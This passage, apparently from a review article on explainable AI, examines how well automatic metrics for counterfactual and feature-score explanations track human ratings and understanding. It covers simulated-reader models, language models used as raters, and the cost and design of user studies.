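People's satisfaction depends heavily on whether they find a suggestion feasible, yet the computed metrics barely track their ratings. These findings are compatible because none of the Bielefeld study's five questions covered whether anyone could make the changes, and none of its seven metrics measured actionability. A question about feasibility would make no sense for mushrooms. The researchers suggest that actionability may influence ratings and leave it for future work.

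The same words also have different meanings for programs and people:

| Word | What programs compute | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | How near the altered case is to the training data | Whether the explanation makes sense to them |
| Completeness | How much of the model's reasoning the changed features cover | Whether the explanation is enough to account for the outcome |
| Trust | Whether the altered case lies nearer to its new class than to others | Whether the changes would really work |
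| Feasibility | Whether the change is valid, plausible and within set limits | Whether the steps are practical |

In one CounterEval scenario, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. The explanation given is that she must get a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. This changes one feature, and many people in the data have a degree, so it would score well on sparsity and probably on closeness. Whether it is practical depends on factors missing from the data, such as tuition fees, childcare and how long she can wait. The same suggestion would get identical scores for an otherwise identical woman with savings and free evenings.

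Trust differs from the program's check in a similar way. The program can verify that its model would predict a higher income for her with a degree, but the raters had to judge whether a degree would actually raise her income. The sentence they read does not mention a model. Every valid counterfactual passes the program's check, so validity cannot explain why people believe some more than others.

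Developers have tried to bring computed scores closer to such judgments. *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) includes a measure called directional coherence, which penalises a suggestion if any one of its changes would, by itself, push the prediction the wrong way. For example, it would penalise a suggestion that someone could get a loan by raising their income a lot and lowering their savings a little, because lower savings normally hurt an application. This should catch some of the advice that confused VanNostrand and colleagues' participants, but not all of it, because some models do favour poorer applicants in some cases.

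Guessing which changes people find difficult is less promising. In their first study, with 20 people, Choudhury and colleagues weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. They then showed people pairs of suggestions, one closer by plain distance and the other by weighted distance. People chose the weighted option only about 36% of the time, so the guessed weights matched their preferences less well than plain distance did. One participant would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than borrow less. The guess that people would prefer a round target income such as $5,500 to one of $5,257.29 also failed in the later interviews, where choices split about evenly.

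Weights learned from each person's own choices worked much better. Choudhury and colleagues combined these weights with the limits people had set for each feature to model how people choose. The model assumes that people first rule out any option that exceeds one of their limits, then take whichever remaining option is easiest for them. When both options were within a person's limits, the model predicted the choice in 27 of 32 cases (84%). This is a small sample, and the researchers had developed the model from the same interviews.

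Researchers can therefore measure perceived feasibility and, to some extent, compute it, provided that the information comes from the person concerned. Questionnaires can capture it too. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) found that people's ratings on a set of questions about actionability agreed with the choices other people made when comparing the same explanations in pairs. Collecting enough answers is difficult. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating how burdensome people find different changes. Models like Choudhury's, which learn from paired choices, did best, but only after language models had supplied extra choices.

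The user's limits probably matter more than small differences in distance. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, such differences did not affect whether the 362 participants accepted a suggestion. Participants may have considered only whether they could carry it out, and cared little how far below their limit it fell. If so, few applicants will notice when a program reduces the distance by a few more units.

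### What the benchmarks still measure

Researchers still compare methods by computed scores. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) built a shared test of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 data sets, because earlier comparisons had used different data, models and definitions. The test solves that problem, but the definitions remain unsettled. CEL defines sparsity as the fraction of features changed, whereas the Bielefeld researchers used the number changed. CEL measures proximity partly by straight-line distance, and plausibility by how probable the altered case is under a separate model of the data. Even if a later study found that people's ratings agree with one measure of plausibility, developers would still have to check whether the ratings agree with the others.

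Furman and colleagues write that their evaluation ensures "high-quality, actionable, and realistic explanations". Their software can record which features a person may change, but the benchmark scores explanations on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, not on actionability. The comparison also did not include any ratings from readers.

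## Computer models that stand in for the reader

Some researchers have tried to avoid recruiting new readers each time by building programs that predict how people would respond. Unlike automatic metrics, these programs learn from data on people, such as how long they take to read a chart, how they reason about a case or how they rate an explanation.

### Counting the bends in a chart

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to quantify the mental load of reading a chart. Its charts explain a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature. To predict a house price, the reader looks up each feature's contribution on its curve and adds them up.

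The unit of load is the "visual chunk", a stretch of curve between turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and therefore three chunks. If a feature has a straight-line effect, the chart can show either a straight line or a "lollipop", a dot on a stalk whose position gives the multiplier. The total is

$$\text{load} \propto C + \alpha L + \beta B$$

where $C$ is the number of chunks in the curves, $L$ the number of straight-line graphs and $B$ the number of lollipops.

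To estimate the weights, the researchers timed 305 people as they each studied one of 27 charts, knowing they would have to answer questions from memory. A straight-line graph took as much effort as 1.83 chunks. Together with the reader's age and accuracy of recall, the counts explained 34% of the variation in reading time (on a logarithmic scale).

The evidence for chunks is weaker than this suggests. In the fitted equation, an extra curve lengthened reading time (coefficient 0.385), but an extra chunk without an extra curve slightly shortened it (−0.073). Chunks increased the load only when the researchers assumed that the number of curves rises in step with the number of chunks, as it mostly did in their charts. The data therefore show that people take longer to read more curves, but not that they take longer to read a curve with more chunks.

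COGAM tries to make an explanation quicker to read with little loss of accuracy, by smoothing curves, straightening them or dropping features. In the main test, 398 people saw either the full set of curves, a version with only straight-line effects, or COGAM's mixture. People read the mixture faster than the full curves and remembered it better. But participants also answered counterfactual questions, the task closest to recourse, by using the chart to work out how much the price would change if a feature changed. People with the full curves, which had the highest cognitive load, made the smallest errors on these questions, and people with only straight-line effects made the largest.

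Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, tested the effect of bends more directly. They showed 57 people single curves without labels, 144 in all, and asked how much mental effort each one took. The number of peaks and troughs, which on a smooth curve is always one less than the number of chunks, explained 86.4% of the variation in the ratings. Bendier curves therefore at least feel harder. The figure is much higher than 34% partly because the researchers averaged at least 12 people's ratings for each curve, which removes most of the differences between readers. They did not examine whether people read the high-effort curves less accurately.

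### Listening to people read feature scores

A load score can't predict what a reader will conclude. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tried to predict readers' answers by imitating the steps of their reasoning. Lim also worked on COGAM and on the incremental explanations of house prices.

They began by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, such as whether it had graded a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five features. Each student tried two of three conditions: no explanation, attribution scores or importance scores. Attribution scores point towards one label or the other. Importance scores show only how strongly each feature supported the AI's prediction, so they give no evidence against it.

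The researchers found four strategies, listed here under simplified names.

| Strategy | What the reader does | When people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Decides which features usually matter and recalls cases with similar values | Without an explanation, or after giving up on one |
| Highlighted features | Recalls cases with similar values for the features that score highest this time | With importance scores |
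| Adding up | Works out which label each feature favours and weighs the scores against each other | With either kind of score |
| Score patterns | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the feature values | With importance scores |

The last strategy is a mistake because, in the loan example, a high importance score for debt could mean either that a large debt led to rejection or that a small debt led to approval.

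### Turning a strategy into a program

CoAX draws on a theory that people decide by recalling similar cases. The influence of a remembered case $x'$ on the judgment of a new case $x$ is

$$S(x, x') = e^{-c \, d(x, x') + A}, \qquad A = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \Delta t$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two cases, $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the old one, and $c$ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. If $A$ drops below a threshold, the program treats the case as forgotten. The probability of each label is its share of the total influence.

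Suppose $c$ is 10 and a reader remembers two loan applications, one refused and one approved. The refused application, seen 1 time unit ago at a distance of 0.2 from the new application, has an influence of 0.135. The approved one, seen 4 units ago at a distance of 0.1, has an influence of 0.184. The simulated reader predicts approval with a probability of 0.184 / (0.184 + 0.135), or about 58%.

In the fixed-features strategy, the program compares the features whose remembered values differ most between the two labels. In the highlighted-features strategy, it compares the features with the highest scores in the case at hand, and in the score-pattern strategy, it compares the scores themselves. In the adding-up strategy, it sums the scores for and against a label and turns the total into a probability. If the scores have no direction, it guesses the direction from remembered cases. A fifth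 process guesses at random, to represent people who weren't trying.

### How closely CoAX matched people

The researchers then tested 335 people on Prolific, after excluding 165 who failed questions about how to read the screen. Each person practised on ten cases with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 36 more, half of them with the explanation visible. Participants did all this twice. The table shows how often people were right, with the figure for CoAX's simulated readers in brackets.

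| Explanation | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores, visible | 86% (79%) | 95% (96%) | 84% (81%) |
| Importance scores, visible | 80% (77%) | 62% (65%) | 65% (66%) |
| Attribution scores, hidden | 80% (73%) | 57% (56%) | 67% (68%) |
| Importance scores, hidden | 74% (69%) | 59% (58%) | 69% (69%) |
| No explanation | 68% (61%) | 58% (56%) | 61% (65%) |

When attribution scores are visible, people can usually find the AI's prediction by picking the label with the larger total. The rows with hidden scores are therefore a better test of what people had learned about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who had practised with explanations did significantly better in this test than people who never saw any, but their detailed comparisons support this in only one of six cases, importance scores for wine.

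Across groups of people, CoAX's accuracy tracked human accuracy very closely (r = .988), but the simulated readers got their settings and their mix of strategies from the same people, so close agreement is not surprising. Matching individual answers is a harder test. The next table shows the typical probability that each program gave to the answer a person chose, converted from the researchers' fit scores. Flipping a coin would score 50%. The table compares CoAX with three standard machine-learning models that learned from the same ten practice cases.

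| Program | No explanation | Importance scores | Attribution scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAX | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| Best machine-learning rival | 56% | 55% | 65% |

CoAX has the best score in every column, but it also has more adjustable settings than the other models, so the researchers also report the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra settings and is better when lower. CoAX's BIC is slightly better without an explanation (26.0 against 26.7) and with importance scores (25.8 against 27.0). With attribution scores, two other models do better (21.3 and 22.3 against 25.7), although the researchers mark CoAX as the best. The 25.7 may be an error, since the formula that reproduces the other models' values gives about 20 for CoAX. The researchers tuned the models on the same answers they used to score them, so none of these figures measures how well CoAX would predict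 a new person's answers.

### Which strategies seemed to work

The researchers also used CoAX to infer how each person had reasoned, by finding the process that best matched their answers. About 14% of people matched random guessing. Everyone else who could see attribution scores matched adding up, but when the scores disappeared, only 32% to 65% still did, depending on the data set, and the others went back to fixed features. With visible importance scores, 37% to 39% matched adding up, and 22% to 35% matched fixed features, apparently ignoring the explanation.

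People whose answers matched the adding-up process predicted the AI best. This result is partly circular, because someone who often answers correctly will tend to match whichever process is often correct. The researchers did not ask the 335 people how they had reasoned, so the only direct evidence of reasoning comes from the 20 students who thought aloud. Their accounts support the practical conclusion that scores should show a direction. Attribution scores led all of them to the same sensible strategy, while importance scores led to three strategies, one of them mistaken.

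Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated readers alone, for example by varying the number of features from one to nine. Extra features made the simulated readers more accurate when attribution scores were visible and less accurate when there was no explanation. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses to test on people. Their participants had seen only five features, so the simulations rely on the assumption that people don't change strategy when there are more.

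CoAX doesn't cover counterfactuals, but the researchers suggest treating each one as an extra remembered case. In the loan example, a simulated reader would remember a refusal (income 40, debt 15) and an approval (income 40, debt 10). An application with an income of 38 and a debt of 10 is much closer to the approval, so the simulated reader would wrongly expect the lender to accept it. The idea is promising because many of VanNostrand and colleagues' participants who saw single-value counterfactuals described judging by closeness in this way.

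### Rules or weights

*Rules or Weights?* (2026), published slightly earlier by the same three researchers, compared two ways of explaining a whole model. Weights are multipliers, like the 2 for income and −3 for debt in the loan example, and rules form a small decision tree. The researchers first listened to 24 undergraduates, then tested 340 people on Prolific, excluding another 300 who failed the comprehension questions. Participants saw weights, rules or a mixture of both for an AI that judged wines or mushrooms from six features. They each predicted the AI's decision in 40 cases, then tried to reverse its decision in 40 more by changing one feature.

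| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting for wines, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Predicting for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Reversing the decision for wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| Reversing the decision for mushrooms | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The better format depends on the data. The researchers note that the mushroom data followed a straight-line pattern less closely, which suits a tree, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

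How well people do also depends on whether they can still see the explanation. People with rules got 63.9% right on both data sets when the tree was hidden, but 74.8% (wines) and 78.7% (mushrooms) when it was visible. A reader who forgets one threshold can follow the wrong path through the tree. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. For people with weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that weights are easier to absorb, but people may not have used them much even when they were visible, and the experiment had no group without explanations to rule this out. Forgetting also matters less to a refused applicant, who can reread the letter.

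People found it much harder to reverse a decision than to predict one, partly because both formats only approximated the AI, agreeing with it in 90% of cases. Someone who moves a feature just past a threshold in the tree may therefore not have moved it far enough to change the AI's decision.

### Choosing a strategy by its cost

CoXAM, the program in this study, has to choose strategies as well as carry them out. When given weights, some students multiplied and added roughly, while others went by a general impression, for example that a high alcohol content favours one label. When trying to reverse a decision, some worked backwards from the total, some moved a feature across a threshold, and some repeated what they had done last time.

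For rough calculation, CoXAM first measures how clear-cut a case is:

$$e = \frac{\left|\sum_r w_r x_r\right|}{\sum_r \left|w_r x_r\right|}$$

Here $w_r$ is the weight of feature $r$ and $x_r$ is its value. For the refused loan applicant, the parts are 80 for income, −45 for debt and the fixed −50, so $e$ is 15/175, or about 0.09. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 5 has parts of 120, −15 and −50, so $e$ is 55/185, or about 0.30. The simulated reader decides faster and makes fewer mistakes in the second case.

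CoXAM then scores each strategy by its chance of being right minus a penalty for the time it takes, which is about one second for each number read and two for each calculation. A small neural network, trained on four other data sets, learns which strategy scores highest. In the simulations, going by impression was right for 73.3% of wines, compared with 48.1% for rough calculation. For mushrooms, rough calculation was better (62.7% against 52.8%). Repeating the last change was the least accurate way to reverse a decision, but it was quick, and simulated readers given rules did it in about 43% of cases.

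CoXAM's average accuracy was close to people's on prediction (r = .91, typically within 1.8 percentage points) and less close on reversing decisions (r = .72, within 5.5 points). For individual predictions by people shown weights, CoXAM gave the answer they chose a typical probability of 61% for wines and 58% for mushrooms. The rival models there scored between 40% and 50%, no better than guessing, so beating them is weak evidence for CoXAM. For people shown rules about mushrooms, the decision tree itself was the strongest rival. It scored 58% to CoXAM's 60%, and ranked above CoXAM after the penalty for extra parameters.

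### Language models as raters

Researchers can inspect and adjust the steps in both programs. Bin Rawshan and colleagues argue that language models can't yet replace these programs, because a language model may copy what people do without showing the steps behind it. But a developer who only wants to know how people would rate an explanation may not need those steps.

Domnich and colleagues collected the CounterEval ratings for this purpose. They averaged people's ratings for each of the 30 scenarios on each of the eight scales and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. This gave 240 items for language models to predict, and random guessing would get a third of them right. They held back a fifth of the items for testing and used the rest for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

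| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | New scenarios, before | New scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | Not fine-tuned | 58% | Not fine-tuned |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 85% | 50% | 74% |

The last two columns are the fairer test. In the first two, a model could have trained on people's satisfaction ratings for a scenario and then predicted their feasibility ratings for the same scenario, which is easier because the ratings were closely correlated.

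The results for new scenarios are still encouraging, and the best model never predicted a high rating when the actual rating was low. But they come from only six scenarios, and accuracy varied widely between scales. The best model predicted understandability perfectly, which was easy because no scenario had a low average on that scale. It was right only 67% of the time for feasibility and 50% for trust, and fine-tuning did not improve its predictions of trust. Feasibility and trust are the two qualities most closely linked to satisfaction, so the model was least accurate on the scales a developer would most need it to predict.

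GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old models, and newer ones might do better even without fine-tuning. Domnich and colleagues also mention a team that used seven language models in place of the human participants in a comparison of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced some of the original conclusions, but a developer would still need to run the study with people to find out which conclusions to believe.

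### Whose understanding the programs predict

The programs that imitate reasoning are modeled on people who first passed a test. About 67% of the volunteers passed for CoAX and 53% for *Rules or Weights?*, but only 21% (398 of 1,858) passed for COGAM's main study. A lender has to write to everyone it refuses, including people who would have failed, and they may make kinds of mistakes that none of these programs imitates. Both sets of strategies also came from undergraduates at one university.

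*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* found that people's rating patterns differed with their experience of machine learning (p = .030) and medical background (p = .016), but not with age or education. Domnich and colleagues tested six characteristics, so these two results are tentative. If they hold, a model trained on average ratings will suit some readers better than others. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on single participants' answers, reaching about 90% accuracy for three of them but only 66% for the fourth.

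A model that predicts readers well on one task can also fail on another. COGAM's load score predicted reading time and recall fairly well, but its predictions for counterfactual questions went in the wrong direction. CoXAM had to be fitted separately for predicting an AI's decisions and for reversing them, even though the same people did both tasks, and it matched them less well on reversing. A developer who chose explanations by how well simulated readers predict an AI's decisions could end up with ones that don't help applicants change a decision.

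Predicting ratings is even further from predicting understanding. A model that perfectly imitated CounterEval's raters would probably rate the sentence about a debt of 10 as understandable, but it wouldn't show that readers infer a fixed debt limit from it. A program like CoAX could in principle show this, but only if someone had already heard a reader make that inference and added it to the list of strategies. Bin Rawshan and colleagues accept this limit and recommend drawing the strategies from studies of the intended users, because developers may not think like them. They also say that firm conclusions still require tests with real people.

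## Why user studies and automatic scores are seldom run on the same explanations

Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 on the subject. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested their explanations on people.

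Other counts are much higher, mainly because they divide by a different total. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) covers only counterfactuals and is the source of the "one in three" that other researchers often repeat.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers on explainable AI that tested explanations on people | 128 of 18,254 (0.7%) |
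| Papers on counterfactuals that included any user study | 36 of 117 (31%) |
| Counterfactual methods that their inventors tested on users | 25 of 100 |
| Counterfactual methods that their inventors compared with another method in a user study | 7 of 100 |

Delaney and colleagues give the 7% as the share of methods tested on users, but that figure covers only head-to-head comparisons. The 2021 review is also inconsistent, with 21% in its abstract and 25 of 100 in its text. All these figures on counterfactual explanations are five years old.

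The 0.7% is probably too low. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". An abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched on those words. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five included an evaluation with users, a share nearly 30 times their own figure.

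Some of the existing user tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not state how many people took part, and some researchers just asked participants whether an explanation was explainable. None of the counts covers how often researchers scored explanations automatically and also tested the same ones with people, but that share must be smaller still.

### Twelve explanations per person

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* is one of the few studies to collect both user ratings and automatic scores for the same explanations. Computing the seven metrics for all 991 valid counterfactuals was easy. Each participant rated 12 explanations, which typically took 15 minutes and earned them £2.75. Getting 24 ratings for each of the 991 would have taken almost 2,000 people instead of 167, and cost about £5,450 in pay. In a benchmark like Furman and colleagues', with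 14 methods and 18 data sets, getting 24 ratings each for just 30 explanations per combination would take more than 15,000 people.

Researchers can match each rating to one explanation, but they can't do this with understanding, which builds up in a person over many explanations. In the alien game, Kuhl and colleagues showed each player up to 12 counterfactuals, and the two groups clearly differed only in the last two rounds, so nobody can say which counterfactual made the difference. A researcher could average the scores of all the counterfactuals each player saw, but that would leave 74 data points, one per player, instead of several hundred.

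Many experimenters invent the AI and write its explanations themselves, which gives them full control over what people see but can leave no real system to score. Tešić and Hahn's office plant had no model behind it, so no program could have checked whether the counterfactual was valid. Kuhl and her co-authors object in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* that such studies also hide the bad explanations that a real program sometimes produces.

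### When raters disagree

People also rate the same explanation differently. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the explanations:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{explanations}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{explanations}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The second term in the denominator covers people who rate everything higher or lower than others do, and the third covers everything else, such as one person's dislike of one example. An ICC of 1 would mean that everyone agreed. Averaging over $k$ raters cancels out some of the noise and raises the figure to

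$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}}.$$

The Bielefeld researchers reported poor agreement among raters but did not publish the ICC values. If the ICC for one rater were 0.05, the average of 24 raters would have a reliability of 0.56, and reaching 0.9 would take 171 raters per explanation. Even a metric that tracked the real differences perfectly would then correlate with the averages of 24 raters at only about 0.75 (the square root of 0.56). Noisy ratings therefore make every metric look worse than it is, but they can't explain correlations as weak as most of those in the pooled Bielefeld data.

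### How many people a comparison needs

Comparing methods by what people learn takes even more participants. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 63.$$

Here $d$ is the size of the difference between two groups, measured as in the alien game, and 0.5 counts as medium. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A small correction for estimating the spread brings the number to 64.

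A researcher who wants to compare five methods on three data sets needs 15 groups of 64 people, or 960 in total. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of their 100 players. At that rate, the researcher would have to recruit about 1,300 people to end up with 960.

| Design | People per group | People analysed | People recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium difference (0.5) | 64 | 960 | about 1,300 |
| Medium difference, corrected for 30 comparisons | 130 | 1,950 | about 2,600 |
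| Small difference (0.2) | 394 | 5,910 | about 8,000 |

The 30 comparisons cover all ten pairs of methods on each of the three data sets, with a strict Bonferroni correction. Small differences matter because two decent programs may well differ by less than 0.5.

The 26% exclusion rate is fairly high. The two experiments in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* were open only to workers with excellent records on the platform, and the researchers excluded 6 of 45 participants in one and 2 of 45 in the other. But stricter entry rules also make participants less like the people who receive refusal letters. The 26 exclusions behind the 26% rate included 12 players who gave only positive or only negative answers in the survey. Most of them probably answered carelessly, but a few may have been sincere.

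Researchers need fewer participants if they show everyone all five methods. If one person's scores under different methods correlate at 0.5, about 34 people per data set would be enough before exclusions. This design works for ratings but badly for understanding, because someone who has learned the rule from one method still knows it when they see the next.

### Cheaper tasks and their risks

Researchers often save money on user studies by replacing the real task with a simpler one (a proxy task), such as predicting the AI's answer, or by asking people for their opinions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both methods in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations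 were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, people judged the meals themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them also saw explanations. Everyone in the comparison saw both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
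|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI was at fault, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was at fault, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People preferred the similar meals in the proxy task but the ingredient lists when they judged the meals themselves. Yet when judging the meals, they caught the AI's mistakes more often with the similar meals (p = .01). The accuracy scores in the proxy task did not show this advantage. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

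Their explanation is that predicting the AI forces people to study its reasons, while people making their own decision can skip them. In a small follow-up that supports this, eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred similar meals as explanations, as people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

People in the proxy task preferred the explanation that did help others catch mistakes, so the results don't show that a proxy task picks the wrong explanation. The "actual" task was still a ten-minute online job that paid $5, and participants didn't have to eat any of the food. A refused loan applicant has a different task, getting the decision changed, and CoXAM's participants were much worse at reversing decisions than at predicting them.

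### What later studies found

Later work supports the warning about opinions. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security, the public pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group got useful explanations, another got empty ones that added no information, and a third got none. In ten later test cases without explanations, people who had seen useful ones made smaller errors than people who had seen empty ones (p = .0025), yet the two groups had found their explanations equally satisfying. Compared with people who got no explanations, those who got useful ones did not make significantly smaller errors (p = .073), but they did earn larger bonuses for accuracy (p = .036).

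The same gap appears with counterfactuals. Röber and colleagues, in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), note that people consistently favour point counterfactuals in self-reports, but several studies did not confirm an objective gain. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of HR managers and software that recommends job candidates, counterfactuals had no effect on objective understanding or reduced it, particularly among managers who knew less about AI. Managers who considered themselves knowledgeable were overconfident.

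There is less evidence about simplified tasks, but it supports the same conclusion. An earlier experiment had found that explanations made three professional fraud analysts more accurate. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa et al., 2022) repeated it with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The new experiment used the true fraud rate of 15% instead of an artificial 50%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and measured the money lost through wrong decisions instead of the number of errors. It found no evidence that the explanations helped. With only three analysts, neither result is strong evidence about analysts in general, and none of the explanations were counterfactuals.

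### Setting the score before testing people

The most informative way to combine the two kinds of evaluation is to choose the scores in advance and build explanations to match. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line charts into two classes. The explanation highlighted the part of the chart that the AI had supposedly used. The highlight overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on which of four groups a person was in. Everyone practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

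People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. A developer who raised the overlap from 55% to 70% would therefore have improved the metric without any detectable benefit to readers. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. Some people predicted well but described the wrong rule, so a good prediction score doesn't guarantee that someone understood it.

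This design works even though understanding is measured per person rather than per explanation, because everyone in a group sees only explanations with the same score. But it can vary only one or two properties at a time, and it needs artificial data for which the researcher knows the right answer. Keane and colleagues describe experiments at the University of Ulm that varied the number of changed features in counterfactuals. People rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one, but these ratings again recorded opinions rather than understanding.

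### Other compromises

Researchers can study a sample of a program's real output. The Bielefeld researchers used an algorithm to group their 991 counterfactuals into clusters with similar scores. They then drew 85 of them, sampling each cluster in proportion to its size and taking at least one from each. This keeps the full mix of scores with about 9% as many counterfactuals to rate. But the sample is varied only in ways that the metrics can measure, and because it mirrors the whole set, it consists mostly of typical cases. Including more extreme cases would make a link between scores and ratings easier to detect, but would also make the link look stronger than it is in normal use.

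Testing in stages saves more. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), simulated readers narrow down the candidates before real people see any. If automatic checks or simulations cut the five methods in the sample-size example to two, the researcher would need 384 people instead of 960. But a screen that doesn't track what people understand may throw out the best method without anyone finding out.

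Sharing data and software spreads the cost of user studies across research teams. Researchers can test metrics against Domnich and colleagues' CounterEval ratings and compare programs' output with Delaney and colleagues' hand-drawn corrections. But old ratings apply only to the explanations people rated, so a new method starts without any. The alien game avoids this problem because its code is public and other researchers can use it with their own models. The original study collected data from 90 people in five days, but researchers must still pay participants for each new study, and all participants do the same task of feeding aliens.

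Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data, requires no extra participants. Baer and colleagues did this. It is particularly useful for comparing metrics with ratings, because a researcher who calculates 126 correlations, as in the Bielefeld study, can expect about six to pass the 5% threshold by chance. The drawback is that any unexpected pattern needs a new study to confirm it.

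A common procedure would make it easier to run user studies and automatic scores on the same explanations, but none exists. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 papers in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* and found that researchers often give the same property different names depending on whether they measure it with or without users. Their framework links computed properties to what people perceive, and those perceptions to what people experience, so that one study could test all of these links.

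### What only calculation can do

Automatic metrics are still necessary. Suppose the lender's program wrongly told the refused applicant, "With a debt of 11, you would have been approved." The sentence is short, clear and realistic, and people would probably rate it highly. But the model's score would be −3, which is still a refusal, and only a check against the model can reveal that. Such failures are common. The program in the Bielefeld study failed to find a valid counterfactual more than half the time, and readers could not have told the valid ones from the rest.

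Metrics are also easier to repeat than user studies. A lender that updates its model can check every explanation again overnight, while last year's user study covered only the old model's explanations. A program searching for a counterfactual has to score each candidate automatically, which rules out asking people.

Keane and colleagues call the neglect of users the field's "original sin", but they still propose a standard set of metrics, partly because only 40 of the 100 methods they reviewed came with any comparative test. They want to use user studies to decide what should score well on these metrics. Sparsity needs such studies, but validity doesn't because it is a fact about the model. They provisionally count a counterfactual as good if it changes no more than three features, a definition they describe as rough.
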